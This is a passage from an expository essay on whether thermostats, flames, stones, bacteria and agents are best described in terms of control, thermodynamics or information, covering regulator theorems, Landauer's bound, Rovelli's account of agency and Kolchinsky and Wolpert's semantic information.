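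The measure of success is also odd. A heating system that always leaves the house at exactly 5 °C has an outcome entropy of zero, so it counts as optimal whatever temperature the dial is set to. The theorem also lets the regulator respond directly to the system's true state, which skips the problem of finding out what that state is. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows for imperfect knowledge and partly random outcomes. Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" was ambiguous, and worried that someone could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions.

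Conant and Ashby's example of a cow comes closer to what people usually mean by having a model. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before the blood has cooled. They called this cause-controlled regulation and thought it better than error-controlled regulation, which can begin only after an error has occurred. But responding to early signs still requires only a mapping from signs to responses.

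### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a separate result in control theory, uses a stronger notion of a model. Suppose the outdoor temperature repeats exactly every 24 hours, and a controller holds a house at exactly 20 °C. The house needs more heat at night, but the error is always zero, so no change in the error prompts the controller to supply more. The controller must therefore generate its own 24-hour rhythm, in step with the outdoor cycle.

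Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind one version of the principle:

1. There is an environment that produces disturbances and runs by itself, a "plant" that the environment and the controller both affect (here, the house), and a controller that responds to the plant.
2. The controller succeeds. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
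3. Once it is there, the controller's changes no longer depend on the plant.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Under these assumptions, each state of the environment corresponds to a state of the controller, though several environment states may correspond to the same controller state. The correspondence still holds after both move to their next states, so the controller works like a simplified running copy of the environment, as a clock does for the daily cycle. This makes it a much better candidate for a model than a fixed list of responses.

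The assumptions are demanding, though. Baltieri and colleagues call the third quite strong, because a controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin of error must keep reacting to the noise. An ordinary thermostat also violates it, since it never stops responding to the room's temperature. They find the fourth hard to motivate. Without it, they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself.

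They also show that a model of this kind has a Bayesian interpretation. In Bayesian filtering, a reasoner uses each observation to update its beliefs about something hidden and changing. An observer can treat each state of the controller as a belief that the environment is in one of the corresponding states, with no probabilities assigned to them. As the controller moves to its next state, the belief changes as the filtering rules require. But the controller essentially ignores its observations. Similarly, a clock that reads 3 a.m. carries information about how cold it is outside if the temperature follows its usual daily pattern, but it would show the same time during a heatwave.

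Virgo and colleagues drop most of the assumptions and let observations matter. An observer chooses which joint states of an agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one set of good states that the pair never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors.

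Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator, but a regulator's beliefs may be trivial. By their definition, a stone at the bottom of a dry well is a good regulator of its own depth, and its "belief" can be that anything might be happening above. They accept this and use it to explain why some simple robots do their jobs with no apparent model. But it means successful regulation alone doesn't show that a system has any useful information.

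### World models in agents with many goals

A thermostat has one goal. Richens and colleagues asked what follows if an agent can achieve a great many different goals, and found that it must encode a predictive model of its environment. They mean a model of what each action is likely to lead to from each state. (The term varies a good deal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators.)

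The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them fully, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time. Every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or choices between such sequences. For every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, then the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions, given a goal and what has happened so far) determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

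√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.11 when n is 51. When n is 2 it is about 0.75, which makes the estimate useless.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a button lights a lamp 70% of the time, and the agent must press it ten times. The agent can bet that the lamp will light at most r times or more than r times. An ideal agent picks "more than r" when r is 6 or less and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. An observer can infer from this switch that the probability is around 0.7, without looking inside the agent. Richens and colleagues do this for every action and every pair of states.

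By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to encode how likely each action is to succeed. To light the lamp on the next press, it only needs to pick the best button. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

The requirement to do well at every goal is unrealistic, but the method seems to tolerate failures. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The estimates also improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

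### From control to information

Touchette and Lloyd's bound concerns information about the system's present state, such as how cold the house is now, while the world-model theorem concerns information about how the environment works in general. A controller can have either kind with very little of the other. A thermostat gathers information about the temperature but has no record of what a furnace does to a house. The clock-like controller has the daily cycle built in and gets almost no information from its sensor.

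A control description therefore leads to an informational one when passive settling isn't enough, or when a system can achieve many different goals over several steps. It doesn't do so just because a system keeps something steady. Even the world-model theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

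Their method also needs the agent's goals as input. They compare it with planning, which works out what to do from a goal and a model of the world, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the goal from behaviour and a model. Their own method works out the model from behaviour and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so behaviour alone may not determine either the goal or the model. For example, if a furnace keeps burning in a room that is already at 25 °C, the thermostat may have a reference value above 25 °C, or its sensor may be in a cold draught.

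## Thermodynamic description: energy, entropy and the cost of information

Control descriptions leave out the energy needed to keep a variable steady. A thermostat can hold a house at 20 °C only while there is gas to burn, and an engineer can't calculate how much gas that will take from the reference value alone. A thermodynamic description gives this amount. It also gives a lower bound on the energy needed to process information, and some physicists have used it to explain how agents are possible.

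### Equilibrium and free energy

A system is in thermodynamic equilibrium when its energy has spread out as far as it can and nothing flows on a large scale. An unheated house is roughly in equilibrium when it is as cold as the air outside.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that could do work at a fixed temperature. The formula is

F = E − TS,

where E is the energy, T is the temperature in kelvins and S is the entropy. Compressed air shows why the entropy matters. Air in a tank has almost exactly the same energy as the same air at the same temperature loose in the room. But its molecules are confined to a smaller space, so its entropy is lower and its free energy is higher, and it can drive a drill. If someone just opens the valve, the air spreads out without doing any work and the free energy is lost. Physicists call this loss dissipation.

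Entropy production measures how fast dissipation happens. The house at 20 °C (293 K) leaks 4,000 joules a second into air at 0 °C (273 K). Each second the indoor air loses 4,000/293, or 13.65 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the outdoor air gains 4,000/273, or 14.65. The difference of 1 joule per kelvin per second is new entropy. Multiplying it by the outdoor temperature gives 273 watts, the power an ideal engine could have drawn from the same heat.

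### A flame that maintains itself

Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, distinguishes two ways a thing can last. An atom lasts because breaking it up takes energy, so it would survive in isolation. A candle flame lasts only while something keeps it far from equilibrium, and it goes out if isolated. The flame helps keep itself there. Its heat vaporizes the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and sets up the air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste.

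The chemist Ilya Prigogine called an ordered pattern of this kind a dissipative structure. According to *Dissipative Learning* (2026), his conditions are that the system exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, is far from equilibrium, amplifies small fluctuations through feedback, and exports entropy. Hurricanes qualify, and so do Bénard cells, regular patterns of convection in a liquid heated from below.

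*Living systems* points out that people don't think a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself, even though all this makes it sound rather like an organism. Bickhard contrasts the flame, which has no other process to switch to when the wax runs low, with a bacterium, which can tumble and set off in a new direction when it is swimming away from sugar.

A flame does respond to its surroundings, though. *Flickering candle flames and their collective behavior* (2022) models a flame with two equations, one for temperature and one for oxygen, and predicts that it will burn steadily or flicker depending on its size. Neighbouring flames can flicker in step or in exact alternation, so their states share mutual information. But a lone candle burns well without this information, which has no obvious role in keeping a flame burning.

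Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, suggest that hurricanes may sustain themselves without any semantic information (roughly, information that helps a system to keep existing). Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, distinguish two ways a physical system can stay out of equilibrium. A Bénard cell does so because it sits between something hot and something cold. Other systems do so because one part gathers information about another part and acts on it. The simplest example of this second kind is an imaginary engine containing a single molecule.

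### Szilard's engine and Landauer's bound

In 1867 Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, that opens and closes a trapdoor between two boxes of gas. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, it creates a temperature difference that could drive an engine. Leo Szilard later reduced the puzzle to one molecule in a box whose walls are at temperature T:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on one side.
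2. Find out which side it is on.
3. Attach a weight to the partition, so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty side.
4. Remove the partition when it reaches the end wall, which returns the box to its original condition.

A one-molecule gas in a volume V has an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. As the volume doubles, the molecule does kT ln 2 of work, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Heat from the walls replaces the energy the molecule loses, so one bit of information, which half of the container the molecule started in, has allowed the engine to turn heat into work. Someone who didn't measure which half it was in would attach the weight the wrong way round half the time and gain nothing on average.

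Less informative measurements allow a cycle to extract less work. *Information flows in nanomachines* (2023) gives an upper limit on this work that is proportional to the mutual information between the measurement and the system. A sensor that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, which would allow at most about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle.

The second law of thermodynamics forbids a cycle whose only effect is to turn heat from a single source into work. Running Szilard's engine must therefore take at least as much work as it produces. Szilard thought that the measurement required this work. Rolf Landauer's research instead suggested that the work is needed to reset the memory, which has to record "left" or "right" and then be blank again for the next cycle. Blanking it turns two possible states into one. This lowers the memory's entropy by one bit, so it must release at least kT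 ln 2 of heat, a minimum called Landauer's bound. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give a general form, in which lowering a system's entropy by n bits releases at least n kT ln 2 of heat.

Szilard and Landauer may not really have disagreed. *The Hot Bit I* (2013) argues that they meant different things by copying, and that copying can be done without work if the memory starts out blank. How the work is divided between measurement and erasure also depends on the memory's design. *Maxwell's Demon, Szilard Engine and Landauer Principle* (2019) describes a result of Sagawa and Ueda's that sets a minimum for the work of measurement and erasure combined. In an asymmetric memory, erasure alone can require an amount of work other than kT ln 2.

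Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's bound with a one-bit memory made from a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two energy wells. As they erased the bit more and more slowly, the average heat released levelled off at the bound. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports a later confirmation with a single atom. It is harder to establish whether a computation's logic alone sets a minimum on the heat it releases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* notes that attempts to do so have exposed many open problems in the foundations of statistical mechanics.

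For a thermostat the bound hardly matters, since the house loses more than 10²⁴ times as much energy each second as erasing one bit requires. Cells have much less energy to spare. A molecule of ATP, which powers much of a cell's machinery, releases enough energy to erase about 28 bits at most. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) reports Wolpert's estimate that the computation in a cell uses only about ten times the Landauer minimum, while the best computers exceed it by many orders of magnitude.

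The minimum energy needed to erase a bit also doesn't indicate how valuable the bit is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that information can bring an arbitrarily large benefit, for instance by revealing where a large source of free energy is. Suppose an ant learns which of two leaves hides a lump of sugar containing 65,000 joules. The minimum energy needed to erase that bit is the same as for a bit recording which leaf is greener.

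### The thermodynamics of prediction

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, asked how much energy a system dissipates by holding information that doesn't help it predict. Their system responds to a randomly changing signal, as a molecule in a cell responds to its surroundings. At each step, the signal first changes from x_t to x_{t+1} while the system stays in state s_t. This changes the energy of that state, so the signal does work on the system. The system then relaxes into a new state and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

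The system's memory, I_mem, is the mutual information between its state and the current signal. Its predictive information, I_pred, is the mutual information between the same state and the next signal. Still and colleagues proved that the average work irretrievably lost while the signal changes is

W_diss = kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred),

with the information in bits. They called the difference in brackets "nostalgia".

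In the proof, free energy is the system's average energy minus T times the entropy of its state given the signal. The state stays the same while the signal changes, so the work equals the change in average energy. Subtracting the gain in free energy from the work leaves only the entropy term, which depends on I_mem − I_pred, or how much less information the new signal carries about the state than the old one did.

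For example, suppose the signal is "hot" or "cold" equally often and stays the same from one step to the next 80% of the time, and the system's state matches the current signal 90% of the time. The state then carries 0.53 bits about the current signal and 0.17 bits about the next. The other 0.36 bits are nostalgia, which wastes about 10⁻²¹ joules per step at 300 K. If each signal were independent of the previous one, all 0.53 bits would be nostalgia.

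The result depends on several assumptions:

- The system starts in equilibrium and stays in contact with a single heat bath at a fixed temperature.
- Its next state depends only on its present state and the signal.
- It has no effect on the signal.

The formula also leaves out dissipation while the system relaxes, so the total nostalgia over a whole run is only a lower limit on dissipation. Quenneville and Sivak (2018) found in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* that, in simple models, nostalgia accounts for all of the dissipation when the signal changes extremely slowly.

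Still and colleagues concluded that any system that keeps a memory of its environment must be predictive to be as efficient as possible. But a system with no memory has no nostalgia either, so the theorem gives no reason to have a memory. They add a biological reason, which is that many biological functions require some correspondence between a system and its environment. The theorem also assumes that the system has no effect on the signal, which rules out most controllers. A thermostat, for instance, changes the temperature it senses. The theorem therefore applies much better to a passive sensor than to anything that acts on what it measures.

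### Rovelli on agency

In *Agency in Physics*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020) tries to account for agency in thermodynamic terms. He argues that to call something an agent is to leave some of the physical causes of its behaviour out of the description. For someone modelling the Moon's surface, a meteorite is an agent in this sense. He calls people "independent agents", whose internal workings are too complex for others to reconstruct. In a large-scale description, a person at a door has two possible futures, and microscopic details that the description omits determine which one happens.

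This leaves two puzzles. The microscopic laws work equally well in both directions of time, yet agents affect only the future. And a choice among N options produces log₂ N bits of information, which must come from somewhere. Rovelli attributes both to the growth of entropy.

In his model, the agent is a hot body and the world consists of N colder parts, all at the same temperature. Occasionally the agent interacts with one part at random. Heat flows into it, and for a while that part is warmer than the others, so the agent has in effect picked one option out of N. If the heat is Q, the entropy produced is

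Q/T_world − Q/T_agent,

and Rovelli argues that this has to cover the information. Picking one of two options therefore requires at least k ln 2 of entropy. With the world at 300 K and the agent at 330 K, the agent must give up at least 3.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. If they are at the same temperature, no entropy is produced and there can be no choice.

The model helps explain why actions leave traces in the future and not in the past, and why a world in complete equilibrium would contain no agents. *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022) adds that the world's entropy gradient creates opportunities to use information to guide behaviour, and that evolution has exploited these opportunities.

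Rovelli's model doesn't explain what makes one option better than another for the agent. The hot body has no sensor and no goal, and a hot pebble that falls at random into one of ten buckets of water would fit the model just as well. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that Rovelli's notion of agency covers every interacting physical system, and they wonder why anyone would distinguish it from mere interaction. Their objection is a little unfair to Rovelli, who separates several kinds of agent, but it seems right about the model.

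Rovelli's example of a chess computer supports the same conclusion. The program's rules determine its move, so in his view the choice itself produces no entropy, although the machine gives off heat as it runs. The entropy condition therefore applies to choices that a large-scale description can't predict, whether or not they serve a purpose, so a random leak of heat meets it but a calculated chess move need not.

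### Limits and budgets

A thermodynamic description is the right one for finding out whether a process is possible, how long it can last or how much energy it will use. It explains why a candle goes out under a jar, and ascribing goals or information to the flame would add nothing. It also lets a physicist reject a machine that supposedly runs forever on the heat of a room, without examining its design.

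A thermodynamic description is much less useful for predicting which of the energetically possible things a system will do. On a steady night at 0 °C, the furnace on a timer uses the same amount of gas as the one with a thermostat, and the two houses produce entropy at the same average rate. You could not tell from the gas bills that only the house with the thermostat will stay warm when a cold front arrives.

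Kolchinsky and Wolpert similarly caution that a system's rate of entropy production may have no clear relationship to its ability to maintain itself. They also imagine a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. The mutant could starve even if it used the same amount of energy on sensing and swimming as a normal bacterium and gathered the same number of bits.

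## Informational description and the worry that everything carries information

As the mutant bacterium illustrates, counting bits can't show whether information benefits a system. Describing a system informationally can also mean at least three things: that its states correlate with something else, that its behaviour has a pattern linking its past to its future, or that it uses information to achieve something. Nearly everything correlates with something, but far fewer things use the correlation.

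### Correlation

Mutual information measures correlation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that Shannon studied how to transmit messages accurately and deliberately set aside what the messages mean. Mutual information is also symmetric. The bend of a thermostat's metal strip carries as many bits about the air temperature as the air temperature carries about the bend.

Two things can carry information about each other even if neither affects the other. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) point out in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* that mutual information can come from a shared cause. For example, thermometers in two neighbouring gardens share information because they are in the same weather.

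### Causal states

Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield helped to develop, is an approach to finding structure in how a process unfolds over time. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. To predict as well as possible, an observer needs to remember only the current causal state.

Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, work through a random sequence of 0s and 1s that never contains two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while after a 0 it is always 1. All pasts that end in 1 therefore form one causal state, A, and all pasts that end in 0 form another, B. The process moves from A to B half the time and always returns from B to A on the next step, so it spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B.

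The entropy of the causal states is the process's statistical complexity, which here is

(2/3) × log₂ (3/2) + (1/3) × log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits.

This is how much an ideal predictor has to store. The next symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty in state A and none in state B, or two-thirds of a bit on average. Without memory, the uncertainty would be 0.918 bits, so storing the state reduces it by about 0.25 bits per step.

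A biased coin has one causal state, because its past doesn't help predict its future, and its statistical complexity is zero. The sequence 010101… has two causal states and a complexity of 1 bit. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) describes a process in which 1s come only in blocks of even length. Its complexity is 0.918 bits, but the last symbol is not always enough to identify the causal state. A predictor has to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, however long the block is.

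The definition requires the smallest set of states that predicts optimally. *Computational Mechanics* explains that without this requirement, anyone could get a higher complexity for the same process by adding redundant states to the model.

Crutchfield and Jurgens use causal states to build a theory of meaning for an agent with an internal model. The meaning of an observation is the causal state it takes the agent to, and the degree of meaning is log₂ (1/p), where p is the probability of that state. In their sequence with no double 0s, a 0 has 1.585 bits of meaning and a 1 has 0.585 bits. The average is again 0.918 bits.

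Meaning in this sense differs from surprise. A 1 that follows a 0 is no surprise but still has 0.585 bits of meaning. A second 0 in a row would be infinitely surprising but have no meaning, because the model has no state for it and has to start again. The model can also be wrong. Suppose an agent uses it to predict 010101…. The agent never sees two 0s in a row, so no single observation contradicts the model. But after every 1, the model gives the next 0 a probability of a half, when that 0 is certain.

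This is a richer notion than correlation, but it doesn't show that anything uses the information. The agent in this theory only observes, and its predictions have no good or bad consequences for it. Many simple physical systems also have causal states. If someone records which side a pendulum is on at the end of each swing, the sequence alternates between left and right and has a statistical complexity of 1 bit.

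### The sun-warmed stone

Suppose the sun is out half the time, and a stone on a hillside is warm when the sun is out and cool when it isn't, with exceptions 10% of the time. The stone carries 0.53 bits of information about the sun, as much as the crude temperature sensor described earlier carried about its room. If mutual information were enough to justify an informational description, it would justify one for the stone as much as for the sensor. It would also justify one for nearly everything else, since physical systems generally become correlated when they come into contact, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge.

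Requiring causation rules out some cases. LuValle and colleagues randomly decide whether to change one part of a system and measure the mutual information between that decision and another part's response. Two stones on the same hillside would fail this test because shading one doesn't cool the other. But the sun and either stone would pass, because shading the hillside cools the stones.

Di Felice, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Multi-Scale Feedback Systems*, count all flows of matter and energy in an adaptive system as potential flows of information. A flow becomes actual information when an agent, which may be as simple as a cell or a machine part, perceives it and changes its knowledge or behaviour. Di Felice and colleagues add that informational patterns, unlike merely physical ones, involve a goal. The distinction then depends entirely on the goal,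 because sunlight changes a stone's temperature and nothing in the physics determines whether that counts as a change in "behaviour".

### Scrambling what a system's states indicate

Kolchinsky and Wolpert answer this worry by counting information as meaningful only if it helps a system keep existing. They considered two alternatives. Economists often assume a goal, such as making money, and ask how much some information helps to achieve it. But if an outside scientist assigns the goal, the information has meaning for the scientist rather than for the system. Some philosophers appeal to evolution. A frog snaps at small black spots because doing so fed its ancestors, so on this view a black spot means a fly. But this view excludes anything that natural selection didn't shape, and it makes meaning depend on a system's history rather than on how it works now.

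Their own test compares what happens to a system with and without its information:

1. Divide the world into a system X and its environment Y. Choose a timescale, and a probability distribution p(x, y) for how they start out.
2. Choose a viability function, which measures how well the system is continuing to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of X, so viability falls as the system's state becomes more uncertain.
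3. Let the system and environment run, and work out the viability at the end.
4. Scramble the start by replacing p(x, y) with p(x)p(y), and run them again under the same laws. The system and the environment each start in the same states as often as before, but the state of one no longer indicates anything about the state of the other.
5. Subtract the viability in the scrambled run from the viability in the original run. The difference is the viability value of the information.

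Entropy is relevant because there are vastly more ways to be dead than alive. By one estimate that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to 1. A system whose state is very uncertain is therefore unlikely to be alive. But low entropy doesn't mean that a system is alive, because it could reliably end up in one particular dead state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this problem, and note that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the measure wouldn't detect one turning into the other. The probability of being in a viable state would be a more natural measure, but it is very hard to list the viable states of even a bacterium.

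Scrambling everything shows whether a system's information matters, but not which part of it does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling, which merges some states of the environment so that the system's state no longer distinguishes between them. They pick the scrambling that preserves the least mutual information while leaving viability unchanged, and the amount it preserves is the system's semantic information. For example, if an animal has 1 bit about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about things that never affect its survival, it has 1 bit of semantic information.

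Semantic information comes in two main forms. Stored semantic information is present at the start, as when a bird remembers where it hid its food. Many such birds would starve if they were moved to random forests. Observed semantic information arrives as the system runs, as when a bacterium senses whether food is getting denser. To measure observed information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the starting conditions unchanged and scramble the environment's influence on the system at each step, while keeping the system's influence on the environment intact.

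### An agent looking for food

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate stored semantic information with a simulated agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, and food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent has exact information about where the food is. It moves towards the food at each step and eats as soon as the food is within one location. If it goes five steps without eating, it dies.

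The agent starts with log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about the food's location. But it can eat immediately if the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, so it doesn't need to distinguish between these. Merging them leaves three possibilities, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an entropy of 1.37 bits. The agent therefore has 1.37 bits of semantic information, about 60% of the total.

Scrambling all the information reduces viability by 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information. A scrambled agent still eats if the food is in one of the middle three locations. If the food is at either end, the agent starves with three of the five targets, so it dies in 6 of the 25 combinations of food location and target. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assigned the dead state an entropy of 100 bits, so these deaths alone reduce viability by about 24 bits. Small differences among the living states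 account for the difference from 22.1. Assigning death a different entropy would greatly change the loss of viability, but the semantic information would still be 1.37 bits.

A second version of the agent moves away from where it "believes" the food is, and starves whenever the food is at either end. Scrambling its information helps, because it then sometimes goes the right way by accident. The value of its information is −13.7 bits, but it still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, because the amount includes every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms the agent. Correlations alone can't be mistaken, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert think information with negative value can be.

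LuValle and colleagues found the same split in a simpler setting. A coin toss sets a challenge, and a controller has to produce the matching response. Its sensor and actuator are each wrong 10% of the time, and its memory is wrong 5% of the time. One controller acts on what its memory indicates and another does the opposite, so each link carries as much information in one controller as in the other. The first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%.

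There is also a proof that a controller needs some information to succeed at this task, although having information doesn't indicate that it succeeds. Suppose the challenge is unpredictable, no fixed response does better than chance, and the challenge can affect the response only through this chain. Then a success rate of 78.8% requires at least about 0.25 bits at every link.

### The stone, the flame and the bacterium

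Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply their test to rocks by imagining someone swapping them between fields. The swap would barely change how many rocks have crumbled a year later. Likewise, if someone moves warm stones into the shade and cool ones into the sun, the stones change temperature within hours but stay intact. A stone's 0.53 bits of information about the sun therefore have essentially no viability value.

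The closest case they discuss to the candle flame is a hurricane. Moving hurricanes around the summertime Caribbean would have little effect on whether they still exist an hour later, as long as each ends up over warm water and under cool air. By the same reasoning, swapping candles between similar rooms would put out few of the flames.

The bacterium's information about food, by contrast, has positive value. If its turns no longer depended on whether food is getting denser, it would wander at random, find less food and be more likely to die. The surrounding liquid has just as much mutual information with the bacterium, but presumably no semantic information about it, because the liquid would persist without the correlation.

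These results match most people's intuitions, but the result for stones depends on which stones and fields the test includes. Suppose soft sandstones lie only in dry fields and hard granites only in wet ones, because any sandstones in wet fields crumbled long ago. Scrambling would move half the sandstones into wet fields, where they would crumble too. By the definition, these stones have 1 bit of stored semantic information about the climate, though it would be strange to say they use it.

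Observed semantic information avoids this result, because measuring it leaves every sandstone in its dry field, and the stones don't respond to the weather in any way that preserves them. This version therefore seems closer to what people mean by using information, at least for information that a system acquires over time.

### Choices that affect the answer

The sandstones show that semantic information depends on the starting distribution, but it also depends on the timescale. After three steps of the food-seeking simulation, for example, no agent has had time to starve, with or without information. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), which applies the measure to an engineering problem, also notes that the result depends strictly on the time at which viability is computed.

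The amount of semantic information depends just as much on where we draw the system's boundary. A thermostat's metal strip would last just as long if its bend didn't depend on the room's temperature, so the thermostat alone has almost no semantic information about the room. But if the system is the whole house during a hard frost, that dependence may keep the pipes from bursting, and so the house may have semantic information about the room.

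Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that researchers should choose a boundary, timescale and starting distribution that suit the system. For people, they suggest timescales from about 100 milliseconds (the fastest human reaction time) to 100 years. They also suggest a more objective method, searching for the choices that maximize semantic information or its value, which might find agents automatically. But they leave open which quantity to maximize, and a search over starting distributions could easily find arrangements like the sandstones.

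LuValle and colleagues propose checking whether results hold across many reasonable boundaries, though they haven't yet done this. They point out that passing the check isn't enough, since something inert would look the same under every boundary.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert stated in 2018 that the scientist chooses the viability function, but Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, describe viability as a property that emerges from the dynamics of the system and its environment. The earlier statement seems more accurate for the examples so far, in which a researcher decided what would count as dying. Kolchinsky and Wolpert did hope that someone could eventually derive viability from a system's attractors.

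The test is also hard to apply to realistic systems, because the full joint distribution of a system and its environment is usually too large to compute. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, avoided this problem by scrambling only one sensor. Their simulated forager moves across a plane, turns towards any food it detects, and dies when it runs out of fuel. They added error to the direction it turned, and measured its average lifetime over 10,000 runs at each of 200 levels of error.

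Small errors hardly affected the forager's lifetime, but errors beyond a threshold shortened it sharply. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the forager's reach to its sensing range. If it senses food at twice its reach, any error of up to 30° will still bring the food within reach. Since 30° is a sixth of the largest possible error, the forager needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, each time it detects food. More precise information does little more than shorten its path slightly.

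How much those bits help the forager depends on its surroundings. Sowinski and colleagues found that when food is plentiful enough relative to the forager's speed, it can live almost indefinitely even with a completely random sensor. Bartlett and colleagues report similar thresholds in a model of a planet whose daisies regulate its temperature, and in networks of coupled oscillators, so a threshold alone is probably not a sign of life.

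### Goals other than survival

Much of what people and machines do has little to do with staying in existence. If someone scrambled the board positions that AlphaGo receives, it would play terribly, but its network would last just as long. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, its information about the board is therefore meaningless. A salmon that swims upstream to breed and then dies is another awkward case, since the information that guides it doesn't prolong its life.

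Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that viability is a minimal component of almost any goal, because a system usually has to exist to achieve anything. This is true, but it doesn't follow that information that serves a goal also serves survival.

One extension, which Bartlett and colleagues describe as the fitness value of information, considers a population's growth instead of an individual's survival. Suppose each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and a plant can produce seeds for wet years and seeds for dry years, each of which fails completely in the wrong weather. Without a forecast, the best long-run strategy is to produce half of each, so half are wasted every year. A perfect forecast doubles the population's yearly growth factor, and a forecast that is right 90% of the time multiplies it by about 1.44. In each case, the multiplier is 2 raised to the power of the mutual information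 between forecast and weather, which is 1 bit for the perfect forecast and about 0.53 bits for the other. The relationship is less direct when seeds can partly cope with the wrong weather.

Other extensions allow still more goals. Di Felice and colleagues compare how close a system is to any chosen goal before and after it receives some information. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) extends the approach from having information to processing it. It measures a computation's value by how much the resulting action improves the system's viability, for instance its ability to extract free energy from its environment. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) counts what a system's internal organization adds to its current observations, but only if this helps the system predict or control things that matter for its viability or another goal.

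These measures can count AlphaGo's information about the board as useful. But they require someone to specify the goal, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to avoid. If a thermostat's goal is to keep a room near 20 °C, the bend of its strip carries useful information. If the goal is to burn as little gas as possible, the same information is harmful, because a thermostat that never responded to the cold would burn less.

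## Why context-sensitive dispositions favour informational description

Another argument for informational description seems not to need a goal or a measure of viability. Some systems respond differently to the same stimulus depending on context. For example, a bacterium in a certain concentration of food may swim straight on or turn, depending on the concentrations it passed through a few seconds earlier. According to the argument, forces and energies explain such responses poorly, and what the stimulus indicates explains them better.

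### Dispositions, finks and masks

A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would respond under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example, and a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) states the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s.

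Lewis thought that C. B. Martin had refuted this analysis with cases in which the stimulus itself changes the disposition. In Lewis's version, a sorcerer watches over an ordinary fragile glass and will instantly cast a spell to make it tough if anyone strikes it. The glass is exactly like the others from its production line, so it is just as fragile, but it would not break if someone struck it. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink. A fast circuit breaker is a realistic example. The wire it protects is live, but if someone touches the wire, the breaker cuts the current before it can electrocute them.

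A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a fragile glass inside packing material. An object can also behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates the sound and tears up the dish whenever he hears it.

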